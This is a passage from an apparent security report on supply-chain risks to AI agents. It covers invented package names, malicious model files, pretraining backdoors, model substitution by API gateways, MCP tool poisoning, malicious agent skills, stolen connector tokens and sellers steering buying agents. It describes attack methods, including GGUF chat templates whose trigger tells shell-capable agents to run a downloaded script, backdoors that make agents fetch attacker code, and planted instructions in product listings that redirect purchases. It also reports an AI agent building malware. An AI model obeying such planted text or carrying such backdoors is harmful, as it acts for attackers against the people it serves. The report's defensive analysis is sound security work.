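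Cline has replaced its long-lived npm token with credentials that last for only one release, but the attacker in the May case took that kind of credential from the release machine while it was working and never needed a stored token. Cline's other main change, keeping the shared cache out of jobs that publish, addresses the route both attacks used.

### Package names that do not exist

Language models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that do not exist, and an agent that chooses packages may pick one of them. An attacker can register such a name, upload malware under it, and wait for a model to generate the name again. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload.

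In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often five models invent package names. Churilov gave each model the same 39,969 programming prompts in April 2026, half for Python and half for JavaScript, and extracted the package names from the answers. In November, Churilov looked up the doubtful names on the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if it was missing every time, or if somebody registered it only after the model produced it.

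| Model | Invented names, % of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | % of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, largely because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The prompts came from an earlier study of 2024 models, in which commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-source ones 21.7%. The best models have therefore hardly improved on this measure, but DeepSeek, the only one of the five with open weights, now performs like the others. Churilov's first estimates were about a quarter higher because they included correct code in which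 a package's name differs from the name programmers use to load it, and packages newer than the reference lists.

All five models in the test invented the same 104 package names. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42% of all occurrences. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of every model tested. Because the list is short, a registry can also block it. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its existing rules left only 41 names on an earlier version of the list open to registration.

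Attackers do not seem to be exploiting this on a large scale yet. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One of the 25 carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to protect them. If 4% of mentions are invented and 1% of invented names get registered, about one mention in 2,500 points to a newly registered package, and only some of those packages are malicious. This estimate is rough because it treats all invented names as equally common, while an attacker would choose names that come up often. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

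Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident for six months, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. None of 87 published names was registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. The groups were so small that the test would have detected only a large effect.

Smaller models probably do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models small enough to run on a user's own computer, and its checker flagged 179 of 823 package names, or 21.7%. Only half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, so the share of invented names was about 11%. The rest existed but looked suspicious. Some closely resembled the names of well-known projects, such as "skimage" instead of "scikit-image".

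These studies tested models that write code, but an agent also runs it. If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails, and the agent sees the error and can look for the right package. If an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds and the malware may run before anyone reads the code. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands. Under normal conditions, they ran install commands for invented packages at rates below 3.5%. The rates rose above 60% in all three when the agents loaded harmless-looking add-on instructions that the researchers had written to encourage invented names. An agent's usual error rate is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour when someone is trying to mislead it.

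Agents also trust names supplied by other people too readily. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that coding agents followed the installation instructions in a project's documentation without questioning the package names, sources or versions. The same models noticed the problem when asked to look for it. The paper also reports that a short security prompt, together with an ordinary program that checked each package before installation, closed most of the gap.

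### Versions with known flaws

Even when a package is real, an agent can pick an old version with a published security flaw. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human developers on this point, using pull requests from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. It checked each package version against the flaws that were public when the author submitted the change.

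| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Changes to dependencies | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Of these, versions with a known flaw | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Flawed choices where a safe version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Flawed choices that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a known flaw | 826 | 1,975 |
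| Removed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose a flawed version about one and a half times as often as humans. Their mistakes were also harder to correct, since a major upgrade can break the code that uses the package, and companies tend to postpone such upgrades. One likely reason for the mistakes is that a model draws version numbers from its training data, which may be a year or more out of date.

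Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether agents and humans were doing similar tasks, which is a serious weakness in the comparison. The tasks probably differed, because human pull requests contained almost ten dependency changes each on average, against fewer than two for agents. Many of the human pull requests were probably bulk updates, which are often made to remove known flaws, so the net figures of −98 and +1,316 may mostly reflect the difference in tasks. The gap between 2.46% and 1.64% is better evidence about choices, though different tasks could affect it too. The flaws that humans introduced were more often critical (23.3%, compared with 12.0% for agents).

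Results were more favourable in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025), which examined 26,760 pull requests by agents. Only 1.3% added a new dependency. When agents did add one, they specified a version 75% of the time and otherwise left the choice to the package manager. Earlier research had found that models rarely specify versions when they write code without an agent's tools.

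The 1.3% is hard to reconcile with the findings of Singla and colleagues, who classed about 24,000 of the agents' dependency changes (45%) as additions. Both teams used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. A few very large pull requests may account for many of the additions, and the teams probably counted differently. Either way, most pull requests by agents don't change the list of dependencies.

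### How much agents install, and the npm publishing flaw

Pull requests record only the packages that stay in a project, but agents also install packages to run a test or try something out. Bloom Security, which sells protection for company computers, reported that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and up to about 350 on a developer's. These figures, presented in a contributed article, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026), exclude transitive dependencies, so the real number of new packages is higher. Bloom has an interest in reporting large numbers, but even a fraction of 350 would be more than most people could review one by one.

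Bloom also found a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing, one of the main defences against stolen publishing tokens. The owner of a package names a GitHub repository that may publish it, and npm accepts releases from there without a stored token. But npm identified the repository by its name rather than its permanent ID number. If the owner renamed or abandoned the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish the package. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes the same weakness.

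The roughly 1,500 vulnerable packages had been downloaded just over 10 million times. LiteLLM alone has more installs than that in a week, so most of the packages must have been obscure. An agent could still choose one, since it may never check whether a package has an active owner. Bloom said it had blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages, though that package may not have been hijacked.

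GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. An unvalidated link between a package and a repository now expires after 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

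## Pretrained models and model APIs

The language model inside an agent also comes from a supplier, and it is harder to check than a software package. A programmer with enough time can read a package's code and work out what it will do. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model will favour a certain supplier.

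Programmers often check a download with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the model file since its maker published the hash, but not how the maker trained it. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check how a program was made by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the results. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for models because graphics chips do their sums in varying order and round the results, and the tiny differences build up over millions of training steps. Two runs of the same training therefore produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with them, so a mismatch would not reveal tampering.

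### How one model descends from another

Few companies train a model from scratch. Suppose that the pump manufacturer's agent vendor, besides renting a large model, runs a small one of its own to read suppliers' quotations. That small model could have several of these ancestors:

| Step | What happens | What it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A developer trains new weights on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web | Errors and planted text in the training data |
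| Fine-tune | Someone trains the weights further on a smaller set of examples | Much of the base model's behaviour, plus any faults in the new examples |
| Adapter | Someone trains a small add-on file and leaves the base model unchanged | Faults in its own training, and unpredictable behaviour on any other base model |
| Distilled model | A small model learns to imitate a larger one's answers | The larger model's habits and any faults in the examples |
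| Merged model | Someone combines the weights of several models without further training | Something from every parent |
| Compressed copy | Someone stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware | The parent's behaviour, with small changes |
| Vendor's product | A company adds instructions, tools and filters | Any of the above, often under a new name |

Compressed copies of a model often keep the original's name, so a vendor may test the full model and then run a slightly different one. Cesarano and Monperrus note that compression can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise numbers, such as prices and quantities.

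### Four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems lack four properties that software engineers have learned to expect: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

Verifiability means that a buyer can check independently that a model is what its maker says it is. If a model provider says it filtered its training data, the agent vendor has to trust the claim. A signed record of the training run would help only a little, because an intruder in the training system could make that system sign a poisoned model. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to check the repeatable steps, such as preparing data and compressing the finished model, so that only the training itself would depend on signed records.

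Versioning lets developers pin a working combination of components and return to it later. The ordering agent's instructions might assume that the model counts motors individually. If a new version counts them in boxes of ten, the purchasing system will read "4" as four motors instead of 40. A package manager would not catch this, because dependency lists do not record the assumption. The vendor can restore its old instructions but depends on the provider to restore the old model.

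A system is observable if its operators can detect a change in behaviour and find the cause. Suppose an agent starts ordering 5% too many motors during the same fortnight that the provider updates the model, the vendor edits the agent's instructions and someone re-indexes the supplier documents. Every request succeeds and response times look normal. Unless the vendor has recorded which versions of the model, instructions and index produced each order, it will struggle to find the cause and may never notice the excess.

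Traceability means being able to list everything a model descends from and everything that descends from it. If a developer announced that part of a base model's training data was poisoned, the agent vendor might not know whether its quotation reader was affected. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators, but nobody could list all the models trained on it. AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a system's components, do not yet show how those components descend from one another.

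A vendor can narrow the versioning gap by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but it then has to trust the file it downloaded.

### Model files that run malicious code

Hugging Face is the largest public source of pretrained model files. Many of these files use Pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. These instructions can import functions already on the machine and call them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack in which the file imports the function that runs operating-system commands and calls it with a command the attacker has chosen. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone has asked it a question.

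Safer formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, store data without instructions of this kind. But Qin and colleagues found Pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. Some came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Developers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the Pickle copy beside it, according to *PickleBall* (2025).

Hugging Face scans Pickle files, but its warnings are hard to use. Of 8,859 files with a scan result, it marked about a third "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues treat all 21 as harmless. In their tests, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Another scanner, ModelScan, raised far fewer false alarms but missed every example of an attack that edits a lookup table so that a harmless-looking instruction calls a dangerous function. Qin and colleagues'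 own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. They built the test set and included the lookup-table attack, which they had discovered, so the scanner may do worse on other files.

Some real attacks have been crude. In March 2026, someone uploaded a file posing as the language model Qwen2 that was designed to give the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. The file was 10 kilobytes, far too small to hold a working language model, but it had been downloaded 108 times when researchers reported it three days later, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*.

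Avoiding Pickle does not help if another file in the repository runs code. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for loading models. By altering one field in a model's configuration file, an attacker could run code even if the user had told the library to refuse outside code. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that in November the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that stole credentials. An AI agent had built it, and 14 seconds after the upload the malware ran on the agent's own machine and leaked the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

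Each GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The template normally cannot run commands on the computer, but it can add instructions that the user never sees. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models. In three, a trigger phrase made the template add an instruction for any agent with shell access to download and run a script. The other two had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software does not read. Their templates added an instruction to begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack the program.

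The five models were downloaded 2,428 times, but this is not a count of victims, since downloading alone does not start the malware. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five, but an identical copy of one was still available from Ollama, another source of models, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). KIberblick identified the copy by its hash, which would not have matched if even one byte had been changed.

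The pump manufacturer faces little direct risk from such files while its agent uses a rented model, because the provider loads the weights on its own machines. The vendor's small quotation reader would be more exposed.

### Hidden behaviour planted in training

An attacker can also train a backdoor into a model's weights, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in its input, and then behaves harmfully. To plant a backdoor in a base model, the attacker can publish poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it as training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that this text could enter training data through public discussion areas on other people's web pages, so the attacker would not need to own a website.

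Attackers may need to poison surprisingly little training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

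Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a separate experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous behaviour survives later training. They trained models on 100 billion text tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note about a routine software fix, that stated the backdoor's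 rule as a fact.

They compared two triggers. One was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a computer at the AI company Anthropic. The other was a string of ten rare characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

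| Weights in the model | Ordinary file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages cover 32 tries, so they are much higher than the risk on a single try. If every prompt carried the same risk, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per try and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The true averages per try would be higher if some prompts were much riskier than others. Even a 0.35% risk per try could be enough for an attacker if many companies used the agent every day.

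Normal testing would probably miss the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about as well as clean agents on capability tests.

The 0.1% of poisoned text was about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare characters, and the largest agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts over 32 tries. However, they trained only one model at that level, and another with 20 times as much poison issued the command less often, on 0.8% of prompts, so the exact rates are unreliable.

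Larger training sets are much harder to attack if the attacker needs a fixed share of the documents rather than a fixed number. For a training set 100 times larger, 0.1% would be about 50 million documents, which would be hard to plant unnoticed. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number matters more, but they tested simpler behaviours. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in their experiments, but they could not afford to test such models.

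Companies cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a model. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that leaked the model's private instructions when the input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model scored 91.55% on the new task, compared with 91.68% for a model that started without the backdoor, so its performance did not reveal the problem. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study found that backdoors for writing insecure code survived safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also lists an attack in which the backdoor appears only after the user fine-tunes the model.

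Researchers planted all the backdoors in these experiments, and neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues identify a case in a deployed system. That is only weak evidence that none exists, since a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests. For now, though, buyers have more reason to worry about malicious files, which attackers are already distributing.

The attack that Hu and colleagues tested would not work on an ordering agent that cannot run commands or download scripts. A planted preference for one supplier would need only the agent's normal ability to place orders, but their experiments tested a fixed command, not a judgement such as which supplier to choose. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, which can be done without knowing the trigger.

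### Changes behind the same API

Most companies rent access to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The provider can change the model without sending the customer a new file, and many firms may depend on the same model.

The best-known example dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of GPT-4 three months apart. Its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount. The first version of the study reported a steeper fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%, but critics pointed out that it tested only primes, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime". The 84% and 51% figures come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. The later GPT-4 did barely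 better than that, which would have caused trouble for any program that relied on the earlier answers.

Providers typically offer pinned versions of their models, which are meant to stay the same, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that API customers have no way to select an earlier version is therefore too strong today. However, some model names are designed to point to different models over time. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI pointed "chat-latest" at a newer model, while recommending its GPT-6 family for production use. An agent vendor using "chat-latest" would have started receiving the newer model that day.

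Pinning a model version also does not guarantee that the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that a provider may change the hardware and software that run a model, or adjust the model itself to block a newly discovered abuse. The paper proposes checking the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which could detect a single step of extra training. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large AI gateway, returned those probabilities.

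### Retirement notices

A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also sets minimum notice periods, except where safety or compliance requires faster action. OpenAI recently gave about six months' notice, announcing on 2 June that an image model would shut down on 1 December.

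Vendors routinely retire models. A customer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, quotes an OpenAI notice that several pinned versions of GPT-5 will shut down on 10 December 2026. Three of them are dated 7 August 2025, 16 months earlier. The customer asked whether the undated model name would keep working, which suggests the notice left this unclear.

Intermediaries pass these deadlines on to their customers and sometimes set earlier ones. The automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. The data company Snowflake planned to withdraw Claude Opus 4 on 1 May, about six weeks earlier, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. A company that used the model through Snowflake but followed only Anthropic's dates would have been unprepared for the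 earlier withdrawal.

Requests to a retired model return an error, so somebody should notice quickly. If the pump manufacturer's orders stopped, its staff could place them by hand. Replacing the model in a hurry could do more harm, because the vendor would have to test whether its instructions, order limits and checks still worked with the new one. Sixty days is enough to rerun a set of stored test orders, but it may be too short to see how the new model's orders turn out when some deliveries take weeks.

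### Gateways that supply a different model

An AI gateway or reseller can also substitute a cheaper model while the original remains available. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements showing silent downgrades and model switches, and notes that misconfiguration, cost-cutting or deceit can cause them. If the gateway uses the substitute for only some answers, no single reply will reveal the substitution.

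*API-TAIL* (2026) sends a service 200 requests, at a cost of less than $0.16, and checks whether the replies are typical of the advertised model. When a gateway replaced 10% of answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The experiments used two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The method scores the replies on the tester's own hardware, so it would probably be difficult to use for a closed model whose weights the customer cannot obtain.

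*AgentProv* (2026) looks instead at which tools a model chooses, since small changes to the prompt rarely alter that choice. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. This method may suit an ordering agent better, because a vendor could record whether the model checks stock before asking for a price and compare its choices with a trusted reference. But a dishonest supplier can prepare for such checks. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

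## Tools, connectors and supplier text that agents use while working

Before the ordering agent places an order, its vendor can list the packages and model the agent is built on, but not everything the agent will use on the job. A seller's web page, a freight calculator or a note from an earlier task can become a run-time dependency, which is a tool, document or service that an agent picks up while working and that nobody checked before deployment.

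*A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides these dependencies into data the agent reads and tools it calls. Bad data can mislead the agent, while a bad tool can act directly on files, accounts or orders. In the paper's example, an agent has to book a flight to a conference in Berlin and a hotel nearby. It searches the web and finds a blog that promises a corporate discount through an outside service, then downloads and runs a code package the blog recommends. An attacker who wrote the blog would need no access to the agent, its model or its servers. Pinning versions, which protected some LiteLLM users in March, does little against this attack, because the agent chose the package after deployment and a web page has no fixed version to pin.

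### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the vendor has extended the pump manufacturer's agent so it can also compare sellers, estimate freight and keep notes. The agent now needs to buy 40 motors.

| Step | What the agent picks up | Kind | What nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stock | The warehouse database, through an MCP server | Tool | Whether the server has changed since the vendor installed it |
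| Look for sellers | Online catalogues | Data | Whether the text is true, or contains instructions aimed at agents |
| Compare offers | Quotations from the motor maker and a rival | Data | Whether the files contain text that a person would not see |
| Estimate freight | A calculator, installed as an agent skill | Tool | The skill's code and the packages it needs |
| Recall past orders | The agent's own notes | Data | Whether an earlier document planted one of them |
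| Place the order | The purchasing system, through a connector | Tool | Who else can use the connector's token |
| Read the confirmation | A message from the motor maker's agent | Data | Whether it matches what later arrives |

The two kinds overlap, since the stock server is a tool but its answer is data. The agent's output can also become its input. If the agent saves the motor maker's confirmation in its notes, it may rely on that note when it next buys motors.

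Planted text usually stops affecting an agent when the session ends, but it can persist in the agent's notes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search could corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. An attacker may not need access to the memory. In MINJA, an experiment cited by Yang and colleagues, attackers planted false records just by sending the agent queries, with an average success rate of 76.8%. A false record in the ordering agent's notes that names one seller as the company's preferred supplier would look like any other entry.

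### MCP servers that change after installation

An MCP server offers an agent one or more tools, each with a name, a list of inputs and a description in ordinary language. The agent's software copies the descriptions into the model's input so that the model can choose a tool. The model therefore reads text from the server's author before it calls any tool. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique known as tool poisoning. For example, the description of a currency converter might contain a hidden instruction to include the company's supplier prices in every request.

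Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, notes that MCP servers declare their inputs and outputs but not the powers they need. A server described as a file search tool might also run commands, and MCP has no mechanism to detect or prevent this.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. The scanner flagged 11.1% of them for at least one serious weakness. Kraishan checked a sample by hand, found many false alarms and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. Most of these servers accepted network requests without proper authentication. Carelessness seems to be a much more common problem in the registry than tool poisoning, the attack that researchers discuss most. The scan found no overt tool poisoning, which puts the rate of obvious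 cases below about 0.03%, though a disguised instruction could have escaped detection.

A server can also change after a buyer has approved it. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had a changed description or destination under the same identifiers. About nine in ten of these had a rewritten description, and many of the edits were probably harmless. More seriously, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and MCP does not notify users who have already installed the server.

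These figures probably understate how much servers change, because the registry keeps no record of tool definitions and an author could rewrite what a tool does without leaving a trace there. Checking a server once also gives little lasting assurance, because at least half of the servers that changed did so for the first time on the day they were published. Popularity is a poor guide too, since the number of GitHub stars a server had showed almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses in it.

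*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers instead of scanning code. In July 2026 its researchers confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414 of them and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to an account in another. This figure is not comparable with Kraishan's corrected figure of 6.8% for servers open to the network, because the live tests covered only servers reachable from the internet, while the registry includes many that run on a user's own machine. A server without OAuth may also use another kind of login or offer only public information.

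Between two rounds of testing three days apart, 41.6% of the confirmed live servers disappeared. A buyer who kept an inventory of such tools would have to update it often.

### Agent skills

An agent skill is a package of written instructions for a task, often with scripts and a list of further packages. ClawHub, the largest public collection of skills, is the registry for OpenClaw, the agent that somebody secretly added to Cline's release in February. Bhardwaj describes ClawHub's trust model as "install-and-run". A user installs a skill with one command, and the skill then has all the agent's permissions. As of February 2026, authors could publish skills without a review, a signature or a declaration of what the skill needed to access.

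Attackers exploited this almost at once. In a campaign in January and February 2026, they published hundreds of skills that installed a password-stealing program. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub (11.9%), and 335 of them came from that campaign. Another scan, covering several registries, confirmed only 157 among 98,380 (0.16%). Bhardwaj reports both rates, which differ about 75-fold, probably because Koi examined one registry in the middle of an attack. The number of malicious skills can change quickly because attackers upload them in batches. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand and warned that the number would be out of date by publication.

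Automatic scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner, partly because the scanners look for different things. Of the 206 skills with a "malicious" verdict, VirusTotal, which checks for known malware, flagged 150, while SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions to agents, flagged 14. A company that blocked every flagged skill would lose many harmless ones, but waiting for all three scanners to agree would miss most of the malware. *After the Party* (2026) also found conflicting results on 23,702 of 61,990 skills.

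A skill by an honest author can also be dangerous. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Among skills whose dependencies they could identify, 49.6% relied on a package version with a known flaw. In most of these, the flaw was already public when the author published the skill. But the agent's input could reach the flawed part of the package in only 3.0% of the affected skills, or about 1.5% of those with identifiable dependencies.

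Flaws in skill developers' own code were rarer but easier to exploit. Li and colleagues confirmed that in 315 skills, 0.65% of the total, text supplied by the agent could run as a command. They tried to exploit 22 such flaws in an isolated test environment and succeeded with 21.

They then had a live agent use 200 of the flagged skills while it processed outside content with a planted command. The command ran in 48.5% of the cases, but the skill's own flaw was responsible in only 5.0%. Usually the agent caused the problem before the skill started. For example, the ordering agent might copy a delivery city from a quotation into the command that starts its freight calculator. If the "city" contains text that the command shell treats as a second command, the shell runs it before the calculator starts, even if the calculator has no flaws. Li and colleagues recommend that agent software stop passing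 such values through a shell, which would close this route for every skill.

### Connectors and the Salesloft Drift theft

A connector links an agent to an account in another service, such as email, customer records or a purchasing system. The customer approves the link once, and the connector keeps a token that gives it access to the account without further approval. A company that runs a popular connector may therefore hold tokens for hundreds of customers.

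In August 2025 attackers stole such tokens from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, offered a connector that let Drift read and update customer records in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. Salesloft said the investigation found that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, and later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connected services.

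From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat-intelligence team reported that the attackers searched the copied records for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google's team said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

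The attackers' requests appeared to Salesforce to come from a connector that each customer had approved, so the attackers didn't have to trick the chat agent or break into Salesforce. The pump manufacturer would face a similar attack if someone stole the agent vendor's tokens for the purchasing systems of the vendor's customers. The thief could then place orders as any of those customers, even if the agent had never made a mistake.

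### How a seller can steer a buying agent

Sellers have always tried to influence buyers, and a buying agent gives them new ways to do it. A seller can put false claims in a catalogue, as it might for a human reader, or add instructions meant only for the agent. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested both in a simulated market. AI agents representing customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The researchers varied how some businesses described themselves. They list six strategies, but one is an honest description for comparison. The five manipulations were:

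- fake awards and certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- false warnings about competitors
- a planted instruction to choose the business
- a stronger planted instruction, posing as an emergency notice, to avoid its competitors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually every manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did well, averaging fewer than one of three possible payments to the manipulative business, though the emergency notice had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulator. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, so a filter for instructions alone would not have protected them.

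Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to manipulation, always took the first offer in some conditions. If the ordering agent behaves like this, a dishonest seller could win orders without any of the tricks above, by replying within a second at a poor price. The vendor could prevent that by making the agent wait for several quotations before it compares them.

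Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested planted text against Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents. The protocol uses digitally signed records of what the customer wants, the contents of the cart and the payment the customer has authorised. Altering a purchase after approval invalidates a signature, but the signatures do not protect the reasoning used to select the product.

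Debi and colleagues built a shopping system on the protocol and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, and in 6 of them this clearly conflicted with the customer's wishes. Without the instruction, no irrelevant product came first. In another test, a malicious customer got the system to reveal a different customer's data in 2 of 10 trials.

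The samples are small, so even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. The experiment also used only one shopping request. The customer had to approve the cart, so an attentive person could still have rejected the shoes, but nobody at the pump manufacturer approves orders below $10,000.

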